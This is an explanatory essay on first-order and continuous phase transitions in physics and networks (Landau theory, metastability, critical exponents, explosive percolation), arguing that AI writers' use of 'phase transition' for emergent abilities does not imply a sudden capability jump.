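# Phase transitions and sudden jumps in AI capability: why the first does not imply the second

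## What a phase transition is, and how the term reached AI

In a phase transition, a system with very many parts changes from one state to another at an exact value of some external condition, such as temperature. For example, ice melts and a magnet loses its magnetism at specific temperatures. The idea comes from thermodynamics and from statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from that of its atoms. Computer scientists borrowed it in the 1980s to describe search problems and networks. Since 2022, many writers have applied it to AI models whose abilities seem to appear suddenly as the models grow. Some also apply it to takeoff, the change from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability.

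A phase transition does not have to involve a sudden jump, though people often infer one from the term. Physicists recognise two main kinds of phase transition, and the quantity that distinguishes the phases jumps in only one of them. Some rapid changes also look like phase transitions on a graph but are not.

### One magnet

In a small piece of iron, each atom acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, and two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way. At room temperature, enough spins line up to give the iron a magnetization of its own. This magnetization disappears above about 770 °C, the Curie temperature. Temperature is the control parameter here, the quantity that an experimenter varies from outside; an applied magnetic field can serve as a second one. Magnetization is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases, because it is zero in the hot phase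 and non-zero in the cold one.

In equilibrium, the iron is in the phase with the lowest free energy, F = E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy, a measure of how many arrangements of the spins give the same overall state. Aligning the spins lowers the energy, but it also lowers the entropy because few arrangements are aligned. At low temperature the energy term dominates and the spins align, but as T rises the entropy term grows until the disordered phase has the lower free energy.

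Most measurable properties of the iron are derivatives of its free energy, F. The magnetization is minus the slope of F against the field, the entropy is minus its slope against temperature, and the specific heat (the heat that warms the iron by one degree) comes from the second derivative with respect to temperature. A phase transition is a non-analytic point of the free energy, where no convergent power series can represent the function, for example because its slope jumps or its curvature becomes infinite.

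Strictly, no finite magnet has such a point. For N spins, each pointing up or down, F equals −kT ln Z, where k is a constant and Z is a sum of 2^N terms of the form exp(−E/kT), one for each arrangement. Every term is positive and smooth in T, so Z is too, and therefore F is smooth. A kink can form only in the thermodynamic limit, the idealization of infinitely many components. In a finite magnet the kink is rounded off. The rounding is easy to see with a hundred components, but a visible piece of iron has so many atoms that it is far too slight to measure, so people call the iron's transition exact.

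In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps from one value to another. In a continuous transition, which physicists also call second-order, the order parameter changes without a jump but not analytically. A crossover is a change of behaviour, possibly rapid, in which every quantity stays smooth and there is no exact transition point.

The same piece of iron can show all three kinds of change. Below the Curie temperature, reversing a weak field flips the equilibrium magnetization, which is a first-order transition. When the iron is heated with no field applied, its magnetization falls to zero at the Curie temperature without a jump, although the curve is infinitely steep at that point. This is a continuous transition. If the field stays on during heating, the magnetization may still fall steeply, but the curve has no singular point, so the change is a crossover.

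### Ehrenfest's orders, and what replaced them

The word "order" in these names goes back to Paul Ehrenfest, a theoretical physicist at Leiden, and to a puzzle about helium. In 1932 his colleague Willem Keesom and co-workers found an abrupt change in the specific heat of liquid helium near 2.19 kelvin. Ehrenfest named this temperature the lambda point because the curve looked like the Greek letter. Helium above and below it seemed to be two different liquids, yet the change from one to the other involved no latent heat (the heat that melting ice absorbs without warming) and no change of volume. Ehrenfest presented a short paper in February 1933, which Tilman Sauer translates in *A Look Back at the Ehrenfest Classification* (2017) and calls a daring but somewhat hesitant proposal.

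Ehrenfest classified phase transitions by the lowest derivative of the free energy that is discontinuous. When ice melts, its entropy and volume jump. Both are first derivatives, so melting is a first-order transition. At liquid helium's lambda point, entropy and volume are continuous, but the data at the time seemed to show jumps in the specific heat and thermal expansion. These are second derivatives, so the transition was classified as second-order. The rule also allows third and higher orders.

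It also had some quantitative support. In a diagram of pressure p against temperature, the line between two ordinary phases has the slope dp/dT = ΔS/ΔV, the jump in entropy over the jump in volume. This is the Clapeyron equation, and at a second-order transition it gives the useless answer 0/0. Ehrenfest required the entropy to be equal on both sides all along the line, and obtained instead

dp/dT = ΔC / (T · Δ(∂V/∂T)),

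where C is the specific heat at constant pressure and ∂V/∂T the rate at which the volume grows with temperature. Keesom had reached the same relation by another route and, as Sauer recounts, found that his measurements agreed with it.

*The Ehrenfest Classification of Phase Transitions* (Jaeger, 1998) follows the history of the scheme through Lars Onsager's 1944 exact solution of the two-dimensional Ising model, a flat grid of up-or-down spins. Near the critical temperature, the model's specific heat grows logarithmically without limit, rather than jumping by a finite amount as Ehrenfest's second-order category requires. Experiments in the 1950s found similar behaviour at helium's lambda point, the transition that had prompted the category. Sauer cautions that a true divergence is hard to prove by experiment. But even if the helium curve ends in a very sharp peak instead, it lacks the finite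 step, so the transition does not fit the category.

Brian Pippard extended the scheme in 1957 to include such singularities, and by the 1970s, according to Jaeger, physicists were increasingly dividing transitions into first-order and continuous ones. This change matters for the inference about jumps because a continuous transition need not involve a finite jump in any quantity, whereas Ehrenfest's rule required one at every transition, if only in a second or third derivative.

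Continuous transitions and crossovers are easier to confuse, even for physicists. Above the critical temperature, no exact point separates liquid from gas, so the change from one to the other is a crossover under the definitions given here. The University of Oxford lecture handout *Phase transitions* (2013) lists it as a continuous transition because entropy changes continuously there.

### From search trees to language models

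The physicists Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg brought the term into AI in 1987, in a paper with the title "Phase transitions in artificial intelligence systems". Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, a student essay, works through their simplest model. One process sets off others, each of those sets off more, and the whole forms a tree. The control parameter is z, the average number of new processes that each one starts. On average the tree has z^u members at distance u from the root, so its average size is

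A = 1 + z + z² + … = 1/(1 − z) for z below 1,

and infinite from z = 1 onwards. This is a phase transition, and A does not jump on the way to it. The average tree has 10 members at z = 0.9, 100 at z = 0.99 and 1,000 at z = 0.999. If the processes branch at random, the natural order parameter is the chance that a tree never stops growing, and beyond z = 1 that chance climbs from zero without a jump. Luu points out the resemblance to percolation, the physicists' model of connected clusters in a random medium. If the tree can be only d levels deep, its size is (1 − z^d)/(1 − z), which passes smoothly through the value d at z = 1. The singularity has gone, as the argument about finite magnets would lead one to expect.

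Huberman and Hogg applied this to heuristic search, in which a program looks for one node in a tree and uses a rule of thumb to prune unpromising branches. Suppose each node has b branches and the rule lets a wrong one through with probability p. Then z = bp, and the number of nodes the program examines per level of a very deep tree is (2 − z − p)/(2(1 − z)). With ten branches per node, the program examines about 5 nodes per level if the rule lets through 9% of wrong branches, and about 46 if it lets through 9.9%. At 10% the formula diverges, and beyond that point the total work grows exponentially with depth instead of linearly. The change is dramatic in practice, but the number of nodes per level rises continuously as p approaches 10%, without a jump.

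Researchers described these changes as abrupt from the start. Shrager and colleagues (1987), in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*, studied networks in which activity fed into one node spreads to its neighbours and fades with time, and reported confirming a predicted "abrupt behavioral change". Luu, describing simulations from this group of papers with 100 nodes and between 20 and 100 links, finds the change somewhat rounded, as expected in so small a system. Chover (1987), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, proved that transitions exist in infinite arrays of model neurons. He warned that they may not exist in finite arrays, though the transient behaviour of a finite array can still change in kind as a parameter passes a critical value. In the 1990s the term came to be used mainly for hard puzzles. Selman (1995), in *Stochastic Search and Phase Transitions*,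 described how computationally hard cases cluster at a critical ratio of constraints to variables. All these authors could name the parameter they varied, and most could say where the critical point should lie.

The present usage comes from elsewhere, and it has lost the distinction between qualitative change and sharp change. Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, used "emergence" for qualitative changes that come from quantitative increases in scale, and reserved "phase transitions" for cases "where the change is sharp". But one of the essay's four phase transitions, the arrival of cheap data storage that opened the way to machine learning, was hardly sharp. The price of a gigabyte fell over about a decade, from over $100,000 in 1981 to around $9,000 in 1990.

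A few months later Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, adapted Steinhardt's definition of emergence. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. They write, "This qualitative change is also known as a phase transition", and, citing Huberman and Hogg, define the term as a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems.

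The citation does not justify the term. The physical definition does not require a change to be dramatic or surprising, and anyone can calculate the critical point of the 1987 tree model by hand. "Smaller" has also changed its meaning. In statistical physics, a small system has few components at a given value of the control parameter, and it hides a transition because it rounds off the singularity. In Wei and colleagues' graphs, scale is itself the control parameter, so a smaller model is one below the threshold, and no second quantity goes to infinity to make that threshold exact. Their curves may show something important about language models, but calling them phase transitions does not establish which of the three kinds of change they are.

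Popular accounts have explained the term by comparison with water. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that researchers have likened the leaps in ability to a phase transition, "like when liquid water freezes into ice". Freezing is a first-order transition, meaning that some properties jump, so a reader who takes the comparison literally accepts a jump before seeing evidence of one. The article, however, is mostly about researchers who hold that the abilities develop gradually.

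Specialists also blur the point. In *Emergence*, a long survey, the condensed-matter physicist McKenzie (2025) writes that the phase-transition view of language models is more than a metaphor because Wei and colleagues made it "concrete and rigorous". "Concrete" is fair, since they gave a definition and plotted the curves, but "rigorous" is hard to reconcile with McKenzie's statements a few pages later that researchers are struggling to agree on measures that show clear discontinuities, that finding the right order parameter often takes brilliant insight, and that the discontinuities exist only in the thermodynamic limit, which Wei and colleagues do not take.

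*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025), a survey of work on how a model's internal mechanisms form during training, bases its analogy with physics on "sharp transitions at critical parameter values", order parameters, and correlation lengths, which it describes as measuring how sharp the transition is. A correlation length is actually the distance over which fluctuations in one part of a system tend to match fluctuations in another. It becomes infinite at a typical continuous transition, where the order parameter does not jump. The survey's list therefore includes the classic sign of a transition without a jump, although "sharp transitions" suggests a jump to most readers.

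*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reasons in the opposite direction. It treats "discontinuous capability gains" in large models as an established finding and uses them to explain why researchers took up the analogy. Few of these texts state which kind of transition they mean. The AI researcher Irina Rish does in her talk *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*. She says that papers on grokking, a rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data, seem to show second-order transitions. If she is right, the order parameter in those networks should change continuously.

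## First-order transitions, where the order parameter jumps

A first-order transition does have a jump, and the jump can arise even though every term in the free energy is smooth. The physicist Lev Landau showed how in the 1930s. His method is to write the free energy f as a power series in the order parameter m, keep the first few terms, and look for the value of m that makes f lowest. In a magnet with no applied field, m and −m are equivalent, so only even powers appear. The simplest series of this kind that gives a jump is

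f(m) = r m²/2 − b m⁴/4 + c m⁶/6, with b and c positive.

The control parameter r rises with temperature. When r is large, the first term raises the free energy for any magnetization. The second term lowers it, but has little effect unless m is fairly large. The third term stops m from growing without limit. If the m⁴ term had a plus sign, m would grow from zero without a jump.

### Two minima that change places

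The minima of f lie where its slope is zero, that is, where m(r − bm² + cm⁴) = 0. One solution is m = 0, the disordered phase. The others are

m² = [b ± √(b² − 4rc)] / (2c).

The plus sign gives a second minimum, the ordered phase, and the minus sign gives the top of the barrier between the two phases. Neither exists if r is above b²/(4c), because the square root is then imaginary.

In equilibrium the system is in the lower minimum. Since f = 0 at m = 0, the ordered phase takes over when its own free energy falls through zero. At that moment f = 0 and the slope is zero as well, which gives two equations:

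r/2 − bm²/4 + cm⁴/6 = 0 and r = bm² − cm⁴.

Substituting the second into the first leaves bm²/4 = cm⁴/3. Hence m² = 3b/(4c), and r = 3b²/(16c). As r falls through this value, the equilibrium m jumps from 0 to √(3b/(4c)). With b = c = 1, the formula gives these values:

| r | m in the ordered phase | f in the ordered phase | f at the top of the barrier | Phase with the lower f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
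| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.021 | 0.021 | disordered |
| 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.012 | 0.015 | disordered |
| 0.1875 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.010 | neither |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | −0.036 | 0.003 | ordered |
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.083 | 0 | ordered |

The values in the table change gradually from row to row. The ordered minimum moves a little and deepens steadily, and at r = 0.1875 it becomes deeper than the minimum at m = 0. The equilibrium value of m then changes from 0 to 0.87 without taking any value in between.

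Like the kink in the free energy, the switch is rounded off in a small system. N components with free energy f each have a total free energy of Nf, so the odds of finding the system in the phase with the lower minimum rather than the other are exp(NΔf/kT), where Δf is the difference between the minima. If that difference is one ten-thousandth of kT, a system of 1,000 components is almost equally likely to be in either phase, while a system of a million is about 10⁴³ times more likely to be in the lower one. *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Systems*, lecture notes from the University of Warwick, gives the same reason why only the state of lowest free energy is observed in a large system.

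At exactly r = 0.1875 the phases are equally stable, so they can coexist, as ice and water do at 0 °C, but they differ in entropy. If r = a(T − T₀), where a and T₀ are constants, the entropy of a phase contains the term −am²/2, so the ordered phase has less entropy by 3ab/(8c). Multiplying that difference by the temperature gives the latent heat. The jump in m and the latent heat therefore have the same origin, and the transition is first-order in Ehrenfest's sense too.

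### Why the change can come late

The equilibrium calculation identifies the lower minimum but does not describe how a system reaches it from the higher one. The curvature of f at m = 0 is r, so the disordered phase is a minimum as long as r is positive. The ordered phase is a minimum when r is below b²/(4c), which is 0.25 for b = c = 1. Both phases are therefore locally stable between r = 0 and r = 0.25, and a small disturbance of either dies away. In this range, the phase with the higher free energy is metastable.

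*Mean Field Theory of Phase Transitions*, a chapter of physics lecture notes, describes what happens if m can only move downhill in f. If r starts large, with m = 0, and slowly decreases, the system stays disordered past the equilibrium transition at r = 0.1875, because a barrier separates it from the ordered minimum. At r = 0 the disordered minimum disappears and m jumps to 1. If r then increases, the system stays ordered until r reaches 0.25, where m has shrunk to 0.71. The ordered minimum disappears there, and m drops to 0. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. The points where a metastable phase loses its stability, here r = 0 and r = 0.25, are called spinodal points.

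A real material seldom gets that far. Landau's formula assigns one value of m to the whole sample, so it can describe only a change that happens everywhere at once. In practice the new phase usually starts as a small droplet inside the old one, a process called nucleation. The interior of the droplet lowers the free energy by an amount g per unit of volume, while its surface costs σ per unit of area. A spherical droplet of radius R therefore changes the free energy by

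ΔF = 4πσR² − (4π/3)gR³.

For small R the surface term is larger, and the droplet shrinks. Only droplets above the critical radius 2σ/g tend to grow. A droplet reaches that radius only if a chance fluctuation supplies the barrier energy 16πσ³/(3g²). The lecture notes *Dynamics of first order phase transitions* give the rate of such events as proportional to exp(−barrier/kT).

At the transition itself g is zero, so the barrier is infinite. A pure sample with no trace of the new phase therefore cannot begin to change at the point where equilibrium theory puts the jump. It has to go past that point, and the waiting time then depends enormously on how far past it goes. If the barrier is 80 kT, doubling g cuts it to 20 kT and multiplies the rate by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. If nothing else changed, a wait of a billion years would shrink to less than a microsecond.

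Rikvold and Gorman's *Recent Results on the Decay of Metastable Phases* traces the first scientific description of metastability to Fahrenheit's experiments with supercooled water, published in 1724. Supercooled fluids last from milliseconds to days. Diamond is also metastable, since graphite is the stable form of carbon at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, but for practical purposes it lasts forever. Defects and surfaces can start the change much earlier by giving droplets a place to form. The timing of a first-order transition therefore depends on impurities, walls and chance, none of which appears in the formula for f.

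How long a metastable phase lasts also depends on the range of the forces. Rikvold and Gorman note that in model magnets where every spin interacts equally with every other, a metastable phase lasts forever in the limit of infinite size. With short-range forces it eventually decays, though often extremely slowly. Landau's formula resembles the equal-interaction case, so its hysteresis loop shows the longest possible delay, and a real sample usually changes phase somewhere inside the loop.

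### Why there may be no warning

Many systems that are about to change state recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists and climate scientists look for this "critical slowing down" as an early warning. In *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, Hagstrom and Levin (2021) point out that the collapses people most want to predict resemble first-order transitions, with a large jump and hysteresis, while the proposed warning signs are characteristic of continuous transitions.

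When the field on a magnet below its Curie temperature slowly reverses, the magnet's recovery time and its response to a small push both stay finite at the first-order transition. Both depend on the shape of the free-energy minimum the system is in, whereas the transition depends on how deep that minimum is compared with another one. Measurements near one minimum carry no information about the depth of the other.

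The formula with b = c = 1 illustrates this. If m moves downhill at a speed proportional to the slope of f, a small disturbance of the disordered phase dies away in a time proportional to 1/r. That time is 5.0 units at r = 0.20, 5.3 at the transition and 5.6 at r = 0.18. Recovery slows as r falls, but the trend does not change at the transition. The recovery time becomes infinite only at r = 0, the spinodal point, which the system reaches only if no droplet has formed by then.

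Hagstrom and Levin therefore expect warning signs near spinodal points, but add that thermal fluctuations usually trigger the transition before the system reaches one. *Critical Slowing Down at the Abrupt Mott Transition* (2023) describes an exception, a metal-insulator transition that shows critical slowing down because the old phase remains metastable all the way to its spinodal.

Some evidence suggests that first-order transitions can give warning more often than equilibrium theory implies. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022), neural networks trained on simulated first-order transitions in the Ising model did about as well on unseen Ising data as networks trained on second-order transitions. The proposed explanation is that traces of the spinodal appear well before the system reaches it. If so, a gradual approach to a first-order transition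 may leave detectable signs in some systems. But the theory does not guarantee such signs, and their absence is poor evidence that no jump is coming.

### Transitions that are first-order in name only

The jump in this formula can also be made as small as one likes. If c stays at 1 and b falls from 1 to 0.01, the jump in m falls from 0.87 to 0.087, because it is proportional to the square root of b. The latent heat is proportional to b, so, other things equal, it becomes 100 times smaller. The range of r in which both phases are locally stable is proportional to b², so it becomes 10,000 times narrower. At b = 0 the jump vanishes and the transition becomes continuous.

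Physicists call a first-order transition weak if its latent heat is small and its correlation length is large but finite. Nematic liquid crystals are the standard laboratory example. Their rod-shaped molecules point in random directions when hot and line up along a common axis when cooler. The order parameter m is positive if the rods lie along the axis and negative if they lie across it. Because these arrangements are different, the free energy can contain an odd power, −ym³/3, which favours positive m. With a positive m⁴ term, bm⁴/4, the lecture notes on mean field theory derive a jump of 2y/(3b). Symmetry permits this jump but does not make it large. According to *Finite temperature field theory*, a weak transition can look continuous until the system is very close to the transition point.

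A first-order transition can look much like a continuous one, as it does in some versions of the two-dimensional Potts model, a grid in which each site takes one of q states and neighbours have less energy when their states match. The model's transition is continuous for q up to 4 and first-order above that. *Walking, Weak first-order transitions, and Complex CFTs* (2018) lists the exact correlation length at the transition, which is about 11 grid spacings for ten states, 159 for six and 2,512 for five. In *Numerical Latent Heat Observation of the q=5 Potts Model*, Nishino and Okunishi put the five-state model's latent heat at about 0.0265 in the model's own units, far below the values for six or more states.

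Iino, Morita and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting signals of weakly first-order phase transitions in two-dimensional Potts models*, simulated the five-state Potts model on grids of up to 256 sites on a side, about a tenth of the model's correlation length. They then applied a standard test for continuous transitions, which checks whether curves from grids of different sizes coincide after rescaling. The curves coincided almost perfectly. The fit gave 0.070 for the order parameter's critical exponent (the power with which it vanishes at the transition), but the true value is 0, which means that the order parameter jumps. Without the exact solution, someone looking at the graph would have concluded that the transition was continuous.

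The error became clear only when Iino and colleagues tracked how the fitted exponents drifted as the grid grew and extrapolated to infinite size. They obtained a value that no continuous transition in two dimensions can have. Although the transition is "weak" and its latent heat is tiny, the order parameter of an infinite grid jumps to about half of its maximum. A simulation misses that jump because the whole grid fits inside one correlated region. A system of limited size can therefore show a smooth curve even when its transition is correctly classified as first-order.

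### Boiling water

Boiling, the example writers use most often, is a strong first-order transition. At atmospheric pressure and 100 °C, a kilogram of water occupies about one litre as liquid and about 1,670 litres as steam. The equilibrium density therefore drops about 1,600-fold at a single temperature. The drop shrinks as the pressure rises and disappears at the critical point, which is at 374 °C and 219 atmospheres according to the Warwick notes.

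That graph has no time axis, and how fast the change happens depends on how fast heat is supplied. Consider a 2 kW kettle that holds 1 kg of water at 20 °C and loses no heat. Each degree takes about 4.2 kJ, so reaching 100 °C takes 80 × 4.2 ≈ 335 kJ, or just under 3 minutes. Turning all the water into steam takes another 2,257 kJ of latent heat, or about 19 minutes. During those 19 minutes the temperature stays at 100 °C, liquid and steam coexist, and the fraction of steam grows steadily by about 5 percentage points a minute.

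The transition therefore takes more than six times as long as the warming that led up to it. The steam fraction jumps as a function of temperature, but it rises linearly with the heat supplied, which in a kettle is proportional to time. The latent heat that marks the transition as first-order also makes it slow here, and a stronger jump usually requires more latent heat.

How sudden the same boiling process looks also depends on what one measures. If all the steam from the kettle is collected under a piston at atmospheric pressure, the total volume of water and steam grows steadily by about 1.5 litres a second for 19 minutes. The average density, the mass divided by that volume, halves within the first second and is down about 17-fold after eleven seconds, when only 1% of the water has turned to steam.

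Metastability can also make boiling sudden in time. Very clean water in a smooth container may pass 100 °C without forming bubbles. If a litre reaches 110 °C before the first bubble appears, it holds about 42 kJ more heat than it would at its boiling point. That is enough to turn roughly 19 grams of water into about 30 litres of steam almost at once, which is why superheated water can erupt from a cup. The stored heat limits the size of the burst, so the other 98% of the water still boils away only as fast as the kettle supplies heat.

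## Continuous transitions, which have a singular point but no jump

Landau's series for a magnet gives a jump when its m⁴ term is negative. When that term is positive, it stops m from growing without limit by itself, so one can drop the m⁶ term. With no applied field, this leaves

f(m) = r m²/2 + u m⁴/4, with u positive.

The control parameter r = a(T − T_c) again rises with temperature, and it is zero at the critical temperature T_c. The slope of f is zero where m(r + um²) = 0. For positive r the only solution is m = 0. For negative r, m = 0 is the top of a hump, and there is a minimum on each side of it, at

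m = ±√(−r/u).

Chance or a stray field determines whether the magnet ends up in the positive or the negative minimum. As r falls, a single minimum flattens and then splits into two, which start from the same point and move apart. No barrier ever separates the old phase from the new one, so neither can be metastable and the two cannot coexist. At a first-order transition, by contrast, two separate minima swap which one is lower.

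The curve of m against r has no gap. With u = 1, m is 0.1 at r = −0.01, 0.01 at r = −0.0001 and 0.001 at r = −0.000001. Every value of m, however small, occurs at some r. The slope at the same three points is −5, −50 and −500, and it becomes infinite at r = 0.

The curve also stops being analytic at that point. For positive r, m is exactly zero, so a power series that described m on both sides of r = 0 would need all its coefficients to be zero. It would then give m = 0 for negative r too, where m is not zero. The curve is continuous, but no single power series describes it through the transition.

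The free energy has a milder singularity. Substituting the equilibrium m into f gives f = 0 for positive r and f = −r²/(4u) for negative r. The two pieces have the same value and slope at r = 0, so the entropy is continuous and there is no latent heat. Their curvatures differ, so the specific heat jumps by a finite amount, a²T_c/(2u), as in Ehrenfest's second-order category.

### Warning before the transition

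Close to a continuous transition, the order parameter m usually follows a power law, m ∝ (T_c − T)^β, where β is a critical exponent. In Landau's theory, β = 1/2.

Other exponents describe how a system responds to a disturbance. A weak applied field h adds −hm to the free energy, and the equilibrium condition becomes rm + um³ = h. For small h, the susceptibility χ, which is the magnetization gained per unit of field, is 1/r above the critical temperature and 1/(2|r|) below it, so χ grows without limit as r approaches zero from either side. At r = 0 the magnetization is (h/u)^(1/3). With u = 1, a field of one millionth produces a magnetization of 0.01, which is 10,000 times the field.

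Critical slowing down has the same cause. If m moves downhill as in the first-order example, the recovery time of the disordered phase is again 1/r, but here it grows without limit as r approaches 0, where the transition occurs. It is 10 units at r = 0.1 and 100 at r = 0.01. At r = 0 only the weak force um³ remains, and with u = 1 a disturbance of 0.1 takes 150 units of time to shrink by half, compared with about 0.7 at r = 1.

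The order parameter gives no warning of the transition, because it stays at zero until the system reaches T_c, but these other changes do. Someone who pushes the system gently and times its recovery can predict the transition. The recovery rate is 0.2 at r = 0.2 and 0.1 at r = 0.1, and a straight line through those two points reaches zero at r = 0, where the transition occurs.

This warning indicates where the transition will occur but not how large it will be, because neither 1/r nor the recovery time depends on u, which sets how far m rises afterwards. Slowing recovery alone also does not show whether the slowing will continue smoothly to r = 0 or a jump will come first, because the curvature at m = 0 is r in the first-order formula too.

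Critical slowing down can make a continuous transition look sudden in time, because the system responds most slowly at the critical point and cannot follow its equilibrium value through it. Suppose that u = 1, r falls by 0.0001 per unit of time, and m is one millionth when r passes zero. At r = −0.04, 400 units later, the equilibrium value is 0.20 but m has only reached 0.003. After another 150 units, at r = −0.055, m is 0.23 and has almost caught up with the equilibrium value. On a graph against time, nearly all of the rise in m happens within those 150 units, even though the equilibrium curve has no jump.

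### How steep a continuous transition can be

Once a continuous transition has begun, the order parameter can grow quickly or slowly, depending mainly on β, which varies a great deal.

Landau's theory ignores local fluctuations. A model with the same exponent is the mean-field magnet, in which every spin feels the average of all the others. Its magnetization, as a fraction of the maximum, is the solution of m = tanh(mT_c/T), which is close to √(3(1 − T/T_c)) near the critical temperature. In the two-dimensional Ising model each spin feels only its four neighbours on the grid. C. N. Yang published the first derivation of its magnetization in 1952:

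m = [1 − sinh(2J/kT)^(−4)]^(1/8),

where J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours. The bracket falls to zero in proportion to T_c − T, so β = 1/8. The two formulas give these values:

| Distance below T_c | Mean-field magnet (β = 1/2) | Two-dimensional Ising magnet (β = 1/8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 90% |
| 1% | 17% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 52% |
| 0.01% | 1.7% | 39% |
| 0.0001% | 0.17% | 22% |

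Both transitions are continuous. But if the Ising magnet's magnetization is plotted at every 1% of T_c, it is zero at T_c and more than two thirds of its maximum at the next point below. An experimenter would have to hold the temperature within about two parts in a billion of T_c to see a magnetization as low as a tenth of the maximum.

The exponent does not depend on most details of the material. Theory and experiment indicate that magnets with short-range forces share the same exponents if they have the same number of dimensions and the same symmetry. Physicists call this universality. Landau's value is right for ordinary magnets only above four dimensions. In three dimensions, the Ising model has a β of about 1/3, which is between the values in the table's two columns.

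The warning signs also differ. In mean-field theory, the susceptibility grows tenfold when the system gets ten times closer to T_c. In the two-dimensional Ising magnet, it scales as the distance from T_c to the power −7/4, so the same approach multiplies it by about 56. Of these two models, the Ising magnet has both the steeper transition and the stronger warning sign.

### Explosive percolation

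Even specialists can mistake a continuous transition for a jump if its exponent is small enough. They did so in the theory of random networks. Such networks have no free energy to minimise, but the definitions of order parameter and transition still apply to them.

A random network can be built by starting with n unlinked nodes and joining randomly chosen pairs one at a time. The control parameter t is the number of links divided by n, and the order parameter S is the fraction of nodes in the largest connected cluster. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed around 1960 that, in the limit of infinite n, S is zero up to t = 1/2 and then rises from zero with an initial slope of 4. The transition is therefore continuous, with β = 1. At t = 0.51, the largest cluster contains about 4% of the nodes.

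In 2000 the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas asked whether one could move the threshold by drawing two candidate links at random at each step, choosing one to add and discarding the other. Tom Bohman and Alan Frieze soon proved that a simple selection rule delays the giant cluster. The mathematician Béla Bollobás suggested that the product rule would delay it most. This rule multiplies the sizes of the two clusters that each candidate would join and adds the link with the smaller product. In an example from D'Souza and Nagler (2015), *Anomalous critical and supercritical phenomena in explosive percolation*, one link would join clusters of 3 and 16 nodes and the other would join two clusters of 2 nodes. The products are 48 and 4, so the rule adds the second link.

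The product rule was hard to analyze mathematically, so researchers simulated it. Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer (2009), in *Explosive Percolation in Random Networks*, reported that the giant cluster appears in a discontinuous transition. Their main evidence was the number of links added between the last step at which the largest cluster had fewer than √n nodes and the first at which it had more than n/2. This window was at most about 2n^(2/3) links. In a network of 60 million nodes, near the upper end of their simulations, that is about 300,000 links. Ordinary random linking needs about 12 million for the same growth, and that number rises in proportion to n. Measured in t, the product rule's window shrinks as n^(−1/3), so it seemed to shrink to zero as n goes to infinity.

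Other measurements agreed. In D'Souza's slides *Explosive percolation in random graphs*, the two ends of the window, extrapolated to infinite n, lie at t = 0.88814 and t = 0.88809, which are the same within the precision of such fits. The slides also compare the size of the largest cluster 0.0005 before and after the threshold. The difference shrinks as the network grows under ordinary linking, but under the product rule it rose roughly as 0.001 n^(1/3), to about 37% of all nodes in networks of 50 million.

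Some of the results did not fit a simple first-order transition. In the same simulations, the average size of the cluster around a randomly chosen node, which is the network's version of a susceptibility, grew as (t_c − t)^(−1.17) before the threshold t_c. The product rule thus seemed to have both a jump and the precursors of a continuous transition. D'Souza's slides call this a hybrid transition, a type physicists already knew from models of jamming in granular materials. The precursors were therefore a reason to doubt that the jump was real, but they could not settle the question.

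Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, studied a rule that should suppress large clusters even more strongly than the product rule. It draws two nodes and keeps the one in the smaller cluster, does the same with another two, and links the two it kept. This picks the link with the smallest product of cluster sizes out of four possible links, whereas the product rule picks from two. In a simulation with two billion nodes, the largest cluster still seemed to jump in size when plotted over the full range of t. A logarithmic plot near the threshold favoured a power law, but the fit could only rule out jumps of 5% of the nodes or more.

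Da Costa and colleagues then wrote equations for how the number of clusters of each size changes in an infinite network, and solved the first million of them numerically. They found a threshold of t = 0.923207508 and an exponent of β = 0.0555, very close to 1/18. This lowered the limit on a possible jump to 0.5%. They noted that this was still not a proof, and added an analytical argument that the giant cluster must grow from zero if cluster sizes at the threshold follow a power law, as they do in the numerical solution over six orders of magnitude.

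An exponent of 1/18 is hard to picture. It means that S is proportional to δ^(1/18), where δ is the distance past the threshold. To halve S, one has to come 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times closer. To make it ten times smaller, one has to come 10¹⁸ times closer. The exponents met so far compare as follows:

| System | β | How many times closer to the threshold for a tenfold smaller order parameter |
|---|---|---|
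| Ordinary random network | 1 | 10 |
| Mean-field magnet | 1/2 | 100 |
| Two-dimensional Ising magnet | 1/8 | 100 million |
| Rule of da Costa and colleagues | 1/18 | 10¹⁸ |

A network of n nodes cannot come arbitrarily close to its threshold, because the smallest step is one link, which changes t by 1/n. Da Costa and colleagues consider a network of 10¹⁸ nodes. One link past the threshold, δ is 10⁻¹⁸ and S is already about 0.1, if the constant of proportionality is near one. For their simulation of two billion nodes, the same estimate gives about 0.3. The small values of S that would reveal a continuous curve do not occur in a network of that size. A later paper from the same group, *Critical exponents of the explosive percolation transition* (2014), concludes that observing the continuity in simulations of realistic size is virtually impossible.

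The exponent may also explain why the 2009 link count was misleading. As a rough guide, if the product rule also had β = 1/18, the giant cluster would reach half of all nodes at δ = 2⁻¹⁸, or about 4 millionths. In a network of 60 million nodes, that is about 230 links, far fewer than the 300,000 over which the network's finite size spreads the transition. The part of the window that grows in proportion to n would exceed the n^(2/3) part only near n = 10¹⁷. Researchers had simulated networks up to about a billionth of that size and extrapolated a trend that had to end at some larger size.

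### A proof of continuity, and its limits

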